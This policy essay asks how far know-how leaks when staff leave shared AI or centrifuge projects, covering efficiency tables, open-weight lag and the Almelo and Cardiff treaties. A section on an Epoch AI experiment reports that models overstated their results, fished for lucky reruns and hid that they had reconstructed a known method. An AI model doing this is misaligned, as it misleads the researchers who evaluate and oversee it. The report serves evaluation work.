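Progress may also have sped up since those estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. This doesn't show that know-how now ages seven times faster, because more computing also lowers the loss and, according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the models' overall capabilities.

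### Know-how frozen on the last day

Suppose an engineer leaves a laboratory knowing all of its methods, learns nothing new, and nobody publishes anything. If the laboratory's methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a team relying on this engineer needs *g*ᵗ times as much computing as the laboratory to build an equally good model.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computing needed after six months | After one year | After two years |
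|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6-fold | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times |
| 9-fold | 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 20-fold | 4.5 times | 20 times | 400 times |

If the laboratory's training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that costs it $1 billion would cost the new team $2.4 billion after six months, $6 billion after one year and $36 billion after two. Few mid-sized countries would pay $6 billion, and none would pay $36 billion.

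The penalty applies only to a team that wants to match the current frontier. A team satisfied with the model its engineer helped to build can still build it at the original cost, and for some military or administrative uses an older model would be enough. Uranium for a bomb needed the same enrichment in 1985 as in 1975, which is why A. Q. Khan's knowledge stayed useful for so long. Governments that want a national AI programme usually say they want to compete, which means matching a frontier that keeps advancing.

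Some kinds of know-how probably last longer than others. A recipe for mixing training data may be out of date within months, while knowing when to stop a failing run could stay useful for years. The sixfold figure averages over everything that improves, and nobody has measured how quickly each kind of know-how ages.

### How far behind open models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these open-weight models show roughly how far public technology trails private technology.

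Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found in May that the lag had averaged four months since January, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it had widened slightly since October 2025.

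The lag is longer for some skills. Lee and Barry (2026) give a lag of six to seven months for computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model by September that scored higher on its index than its best public model did in December. Kimi is therefore more than three months behind the best existing model, though it is hard to say how much more.

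If public methods lag the frontier by about as much as open models do, an engineer who keeps reading after leaving should never fall further behind than that lag. When efficiency improves sixfold a year, methods four months old need 1.8 times as much computing for the same result, and methods seven months old need 2.8 times as much. Likewise, an engineer who leaves today offers a well-read foreign team only about the benefit of owning two or three times as many chips. That is valuable, but a rich government could buy it in other ways.

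This reasoning has a weak point, because a model's weights don't show how its developer made it. The developer may have kept its best methods secret, or trained the model partly on a closed model's answers. In either case, public methods are further behind the frontier than public models are. But a company that comes within three months of the frontier with fewer chips must have very good methods.

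DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a major secret can become public. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, by Raschka's count, with open weights and a paper on its training. An engineer who left OpenAI with the method in September would have had about a four-month lead over anyone who waited for the paper.

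If a consortium's models trail the best by a year while open models trail by four months, its methods are probably no better than public ones. A member that wanted better methods could download a Chinese model and read about how it was made. The consortium's staff would still have experience of building a large system, which a new programme could not get by downloading a model.

### One departure and a steady flow

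A national programme that recruits one engineer and then waits two years to train a model makes poor use of that engineer. It could instead keep hiring, or keep sending its own people to the shared project and bringing them back. The next table compares the two approaches, assuming the programme might train its model on any day within two years. It gives the average computing needed as a multiple of the frontier laboratory's, assuming efficiency improves sixfold a year.

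| Staff arriving from the frontier | If nobody publishes | If methods become public after four months |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer at the start | 9.8 times | 1.7 times |
| One every six months | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |

Each arrival is supposed to know everything the laboratory knew that day, although a real programme would need a group each time.

Even so, the table shows that the value of a steady flow of recruits depends mostly on how open the field is. As long as methods become public within months, a programme with one early recruit does almost as well as one that recruits continually. If developers stopped publishing, the programme with one recruit would need about six times as much computing power as the other. A consortium that lends and recalls staff every year would then help its members' own programmes far more than any single defection would.

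### Whether AI can replace missing staff

A country short of experienced researchers might hope that AI systems could do their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Epoch AI tested part of this idea. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stage of training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

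GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement from the human method. A more generous reading gives 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and most of the 35 per cent disappears after adjusting for time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one came out well by chance. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

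Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, just as nobody Collins interviewed had built a laser from articles alone.

The experiment is good evidence that in mid-2026 a government could not rely on an AI system to develop a new training method on its own. It is weaker evidence about anything else. It covered only one successful invention, and most human projects also fail to produce anything as good. The models worked alone, while a national programme would use them alongside its staff. The experiment also didn't test data preparation or running a large cluster, and both companies have since released better models.

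Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Owen and Bye themselves note that AI can already do software engineering tasks relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that agents make progress where success is easy to check, but argues from two case studies that they can't yet manage research where it is not. Together, these results suggest that a new programme can already manage with fewer programmers. It will find it harder to do without the people a shared project would have trained, the few who know what to try next and can tell when a result is false.

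AI tools do not necessarily help newcomers catch up, either, because the leading laboratories have the same tools and stronger ones that they haven't released. If AI speeds up their research more than anyone else's, the know-how of people who have left those laboratories will age faster.

### Computing as the other limit

An entrant with perfect know-how still needs chips. Abecassis and colleagues expected a leading training run to cost $6.6 billion by 2028, but recent disclosures suggest that know-how can keep the cost lower. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier.

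The G7 countries other than the United States could together finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly five weeks, if all their chips were in one place and used for nothing else. In October 2025 they had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40 per cent of that in practice, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours.

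But the final training run uses only a small part of the computing a laboratory needs. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories also use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. An engineer who knows which experiments failed can spare a new programme some of this computing. Once the programme has applied what the engineer knew, it has to make its own discoveries, and a laboratory with ten times as many chips can try ten times as many ideas.

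Know-how also cannot easily make up for a large shortage of chips. The United States had nearly fourteen times as many as the other G7 countries combined. If methods improve sixfold a year, closing that gap would take about a year and a half of progress, so the other countries' methods would have to be that far ahead of the American laboratories'. People who leave those laboratories can at best bring a newcomer's methods level with the American ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because no single American company has all the American chips, but the other countries' chips also belong to many owners.

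Imported know-how is also worth less to a programme with a small cluster. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a design that runs only part of a model at a time improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. An engineer who mastered this design at a large laboratory would add little to a programme that could carry out only the smaller run.

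Computing capacity remains a limit after a model is finished. Moonshot AI had the know-how to build Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models of its time, and launched it on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights helped Moonshot spread the model, because other organisations could run it on their own chips. A government that wants a model under its own control for its ministries and firms would have to supply those chips itself. It would compete for them with the largest American cloud companies, whose capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI.

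## Rules that shared projects have used to hold know-how in

Members of a consortium can agree on who may learn its know-how, what they may do with it, and what obligations they still have to their partners after leaving, though they cannot stop the know-how from becoming outdated. European governments have had such rules for centrifuges since 1970, and people who design shared AI projects have begun to propose their own. The rules are good evidence of what governments feared, but they have a mixed record of keeping know-how in.

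### The Treaty of Almelo

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) gives the full text of the Treaty of Almelo, Urenco's founding agreement. Much of it concerns competition between the partners. Under Article III, no member government may take part in commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the joint project, or help anyone else to do so. A government that wants to start new centrifuge research for commercial use must first offer it to the joint enterprise, which has four months to accept. If the enterprise declines, the government can go ahead, but it must then offer the results on fair terms and wait up to another four months before using them.

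The treaty also gave members less reason to want their own plants. The joint enterprise had to do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries. If it could not raise enough money for new capacity, a member could insist that it be built by paying the shortfall.

All three countries had developed centrifuges before they joined, and each had to license its existing rights to the enterprise. A group with one expert from each country would judge how much each contribution was worth to the first joint plant, and the enterprise would pay royalties accordingly. The enterprise would own whatever the partners developed together. The founders wanted the technology to spread to other uses, so the enterprise could also license it to firms in member countries for purposes other than enrichment.

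Article IV lets a government use or pass on information from its partners only for the collaboration, unless they agree otherwise. In Article VI, the governments promised that nothing from the project would help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. They defined such a state as any country, including a member, that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. West Germany and the Netherlands were therefore promising not to use the project to acquire nuclear weapons themselves. Britain already had the bomb, but the joint enterprise could not make weapons-grade uranium for British weapons either.

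These limits had gaps. Article III covers only centrifuges, so West Germany could develop its nozzle process and sell it to Brazil without offering it to its partners. The ban on commercial enrichment also applies only to members, and after ten years any member could leave on one year's notice. The treaty took effect in July 1971, so the earliest possible exit was July 1982. Under Article XVII, the rules on secrecy, weapons and inspections would continue after a withdrawal, but Article III would not. The partners would have had to negotiate the consequences of a withdrawal and might have agreed further limits. Without such limits, a government that left could have built a commercial plant with the engineers it had trained at Urenco.

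### France and the Treaty of Cardiff

By 2005 the French nuclear company Areva wanted to replace its old diffusion plant with centrifuges. It became a joint owner, with Urenco, of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes centrifuges, but the two companies still competed to sell enrichment services. The four governments involved set the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

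| | Almelo, 1970 | Cardiff, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must offer new commercial research to the joint company | Governments | Governments, Urenco and Areva |
| Competing to sell enrichment | Forbidden between members | Allowed between Urenco and Areva |
| Nationals of other countries | No rule in the treaty | No access to confidential information unless all four governments agree |
| Who hears of a suspected leak | The country the secret came from, or the joint committee | The joint committee and every member's security agency |
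| Earliest exit for one member | July 1982 | July 2036 |

The Treaty of Cardiff lets companies use centrifuges without learning how to make them. Urenco and Areva can order as many machines as they certify they need, but the governments must ensure that owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information. A country can therefore have an enrichment industry without training its own centrifuge designers. If a plant's operators learn something new about the machines, the governments help to pass it back to ETC.

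A shared AI laboratory could copy this arrangement by letting members run its models in their own data centres while a separate company kept the training methods. The comparison is imperfect because a member could copy a model's weights and train them further, whereas each new centrifuge has to be manufactured.

Urenco's governments already required their committee's consent for foreign nationals to have access in the 1970s, though the Treaty of Almelo did not include this rule. The Treaty of Cardiff included it and added that people should see only what their work requires. These changes might not have stopped A. Q. Khan, whose name the committee never received.

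### The American plants

Urenco also wanted to build a plant in the United States, which had its own centrifuge experts and a nuclear arsenal. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (1990) sets out the first arrangement. Urenco could give its American joint venture only the information needed to get a licence and prepare for the plant. Classified papers travelled by diplomatic bag and went first to the American nuclear regulator. Only authorised people could see them, and only for peaceful purposes. Once the regulator had accepted information as a trade secret, the American government needed European consent to use it commercially or for anything outside the agreement.

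A second agreement followed in 1992. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) reports that Urenco began running the resulting plant, in New Mexico, in 2010. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) sets out the terms that the four European governments then agreed for further American plants. The United States may send the technology back to Europe but not to anyone else. This restriction and most of the other obligations last as long as any of the technology or equipment remains under American control, even if the agreement has expired.

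The 2011 agreement also restricts what the Europeans may learn from their own plants. Some operating data would count as "Restricted Data", an American category of nuclear secrets, and the Europeans could receive such data only if they contained nothing new to them. To show this, the Europeans must write a guide to everything they expect a plant to produce, from normal performance to the rarest faults. An American citizen at the plant compares the data with the guide before releasing them. If something looks new, American officials consult the Europeans without revealing what it is, and the Europeans try to show that they already knew it.

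Even colleagues at ETC could not always see the same data. French staff could not see information that Areva did not already have, and British, Dutch and German staff could not see information that Urenco did not already have, even if ETC already had it.

The agreement shows how finely governments were willing to divide know-how between partners. It is not evidence that such a division works in practice, because Areva's plant was still awaiting construction in October 2013.

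### How the centrifuge rules fared

Governments kept to the rules that applied to them. West Germany and the Netherlands never set up a separate centrifuge industry, although they had little reason to, because they had a good joint plant on their own soil.

Rules for people were much less effective. Hibbs and Rengifo describe thefts by agents of Pakistan and Iraq in the 1970s and 1980s, and in each case the know-how leaked through people who worked for contractors. The Treaty of Almelo already required members to report any reasonable suspicion of a leak without delay, but Britain heard about Khan only years after Dutch officials had moved him off the project.

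Partners have little power when a member is slow to act on a leak. Under both treaties, only the country where the leak happened can investigate and prosecute it. The others may submit evidence and learn the outcome. The Cardiff treaty also requires that country to tell them what the investigation found and what it has done to prevent another leak. This is an improvement, but the partners still depend on that country's security service and courts.

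Neither treaty restricts where an engineer may work next. National secrecy laws can punish someone who passes on secrets, but usually long afterwards. One of the engineers who had helped Iraq came before a German court about ten years later.

Security has since become stricter. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the Almelo countries have shared a data protection system, supported by their police and counterintelligence services, since at least the mid-1990s. In principle, the enrichment plants are "black boxes" whose operators cannot see the technology inside. In practice, some areas are "gray", because regulators need design information to judge safety and the people who build the centrifuges need to know something about them. In the United States, a few people at the regulator and at Urenco's subsidiary received such information.

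Hibbs and Rengifo consider these protections relatively robust, mainly because of who has the authority to protect the information. They name no later theft, which is encouraging, but Khan's case also drew little attention for several years. The black box is probably the most useful change because it reduces the number of people who have anything to leak, whatever their motives.

### AI projects designed to spread skill

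Most proposals for shared AI projects treat returning staff as a benefit. In 2020 CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, wanted a central hub for up to 800 researchers. Some governments might have feared that the hub would undercut their national AI strategies, so CLAIRE planned to have no permanent academics there, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Leading researchers would keep their posts at home and receive large grants for spending part of their time at the hub, where only the support staff and computers would be permanent.

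Under this plan almost every researcher would be a channel for member leaks, more or less by design. The visitors would learn each other's methods, and the permanent support staff would learn how to keep a large cluster running, a skill that a national programme might find harder to replace. A government that wanted to copy the hub would therefore benefit from recruiting its engineers as well as its professors.

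Holger Hoos, who explained CLAIRE's plan to the magazine, also worked on the Oxford-led blueprint of 2025, in which stronger domestic AI industries count as a benefit. Like Almelo's founders, Abecassis and colleagues distinguish what members bring from what they develop together. But at Urenco the joint enterprise owned the joint inventions, whereas the proposed partnership would share its secrets with the members. A country that left would keep its copy of those secrets, and the others could hardly take the knowledge back.

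CFG tries to combine openness with security in its design for a "CERN for AI". Most research would take place in universities and companies across Europe, coordinated by programme directors. Sensitive work, such as research that could help hackers, would go to in-house teams that collaborate very little with outsiders. Full members would have access to both kinds of work, and partial members only to the less sensitive kind. After five to seven years, a programme would usually publish its main results or license them to partners and spin-off companies.

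CFG expects scientists and engineers to bring techniques back to their home institutions, and lists this as one reason for countries to take part. It also wants a culture in which staff share information by default, and in which hiding it without a security reason could lead to a programme being ended. Its position on recruitment is almost the opposite of Cardiff's. It argues that nationality requirements like those at EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, would be too restrictive for the laboratory because it would have to compete for scarce talent.

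CFG proposes penalties for members that break the rules, from suspended voting rights to expulsion, and names unauthorised technology transfer as a possible ground. The threat may deter a government that still needs the laboratory, but it is weaker against one that has already learned enough to leave. Expulsion would also remove a reason for restraint, as the American and Soviet cut-offs did. CFG also wants a plan for stricter vetting and more centralisation if AI becomes much more dangerous. This could protect later discoveries, but people who had already gone home would keep what they knew.

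### Belfield's allied project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, starts from security in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The United States would lead a public-private project with its allies. The computers would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies, whose access would be limited, much as it is in the American-led Joint Strike Fighter programme.

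Belfield describes what protection against a hostile state would mean for staff. They might have to disclose their finances, sexual preferences and drug use, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Some facilities exclude people with close relatives in hostile countries. Staff would work in small, windowless secure rooms, without personal phones and perhaps without ordinary tools such as Slack. Belfield expects these conditions to seriously harm recruitment and slow research.

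Allies could use the finished model over a connection to the project, or licensed organisations in each country could hold the weights and be monitored to stop anyone copying them or training the model to do something dangerous. An ally that used the connection would learn almost nothing about how to build a model. It would be in roughly the position Iran had at Eurodif, paying for a product that somebody else could withhold.

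Belfield's plan treats parallel national work quite differently from Almelo. It would allow other frontier projects, but chip makers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the joint project. Other developers could buy that generation once the project had moved on to the next.

Controlling chips avoids the main weakness of the centrifuge treaties, because it does not depend on what former staff remember. An engineer could take home everything the project knew and still have nowhere to train a competing model. But chip controls work only as long as frontier models need enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield accepts that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Better methods let a country build a capable model with fewer chips, and a rule written for the largest clusters might then not cover its programme. Belfield's plan would also require chip makers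 to turn away some of their best customers.

### What AI firms do when staff leave

Companies also risk losing know-how whenever a researcher resigns. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets, because patents would reveal important technical details. Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret cannot stop a rival who invented the same thing independently, and can act only against people who obtained or used the secret improperly. Protection therefore depends heavily on what departing staff take with them.

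Whether a firm can enforce non-compete agreements depends on where it is. Californian courts refuse to enforce almost all of them, and most of the leading American laboratories are in California. English courts will enforce them if they are reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, while still paying them.

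A year's paid leave before a researcher joins a new employer protects a good deal of know-how if nobody in the field publishes, but much less if the researcher can catch up by reading. Either way, the new employer goes without an experienced person for a year, which could hurt a small national programme badly. Michigan's experience suggests that non-competes keep only a minority of would-be leavers in place.

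Courts have dealt more easily with copied files than with remembered skills. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. Prosecutors could show the jury the files, but Ding had copied them in 2022 and 2023, so the verdict came much too late to keep the information secret.

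Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new one. Proof that an employee took a file does not show that the next employer asked for it or used it. A consortium would find it even harder to prove this if the next employer were a foreign government.

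### The price of secrecy

Projects usually protect the know-how their staff could take elsewhere by dividing the work into compartments, so that each person sees only the part they work on. Suppose a laboratory has ten departments of equal size, and a new programme hires its former staff at random until it has somebody with experience of each department. The programme needs 29 people on average if each has worked in one department, but only nine if each has worked in three.

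Member governments choose whom to send rather than hiring at random, so a member could plan its placements to cover all ten departments with ten people under the strict system, or with four under the looser one. Compartments therefore protect better against outsiders than against members, unless the laboratory decides where each country's staff work.

Compartments also cost the laboratory money, because people in them repeat each other's failed experiments and hear late about what works. If this delayed every improvement by three months, and efficiency rose sixfold a year, the laboratory would need nearly 1.6 times as much computing to build the same model, which would add more than $500 million to a $1 billion training run. Nobody has measured the real delay in an AI laboratory.

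Urenco could probably maintain strict separation more easily than an AI laboratory could. Its customers wanted enriched uranium and its plants could run for years on a finished design, so the operators did not need to see inside the machines. In a frontier AI project, the people who prepare the data, design the model and run the training have to keep adjusting to one another's work. Black-box access would therefore suit a member that only wanted to use the model, but the team improving it would need to see how it worked.

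Secrecy can also make decisions worse. Belfield argues that it contributed to Cold War panics, such as the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, because too few people could check the facts. A consortium could make the same mistake if only one member's officials could see how far a rival had got, or how dangerous a new model was.

Strict rules also make membership less valuable. When the British government and Urenco's German shareholders wanted to sell their stakes in 2013, the Dutch government asked for the power to approve shareholders, take away their voting rights and dismiss directors who put security at risk. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, interested buyers and the other shareholders' representatives replied that nobody would want the shares on those terms. Those buyers wanted a profitable company and did not need its secrets. A government asked to help pay for an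 AI laboratory may want the know-how as much as the model, so it would have more reason than those buyers to refuse strict rules.

The countries most likely to reject such rules are those with strong AI industries, because they could make the most use of what their staff learned. The project also needs their money and researchers most. If they stayed out and built their own models, there would be more national programmes even though the consortium had kept its secrets. Generous sharing would bring them in, but it would also leave them better prepared to start their own programmes if the partners later fell out.
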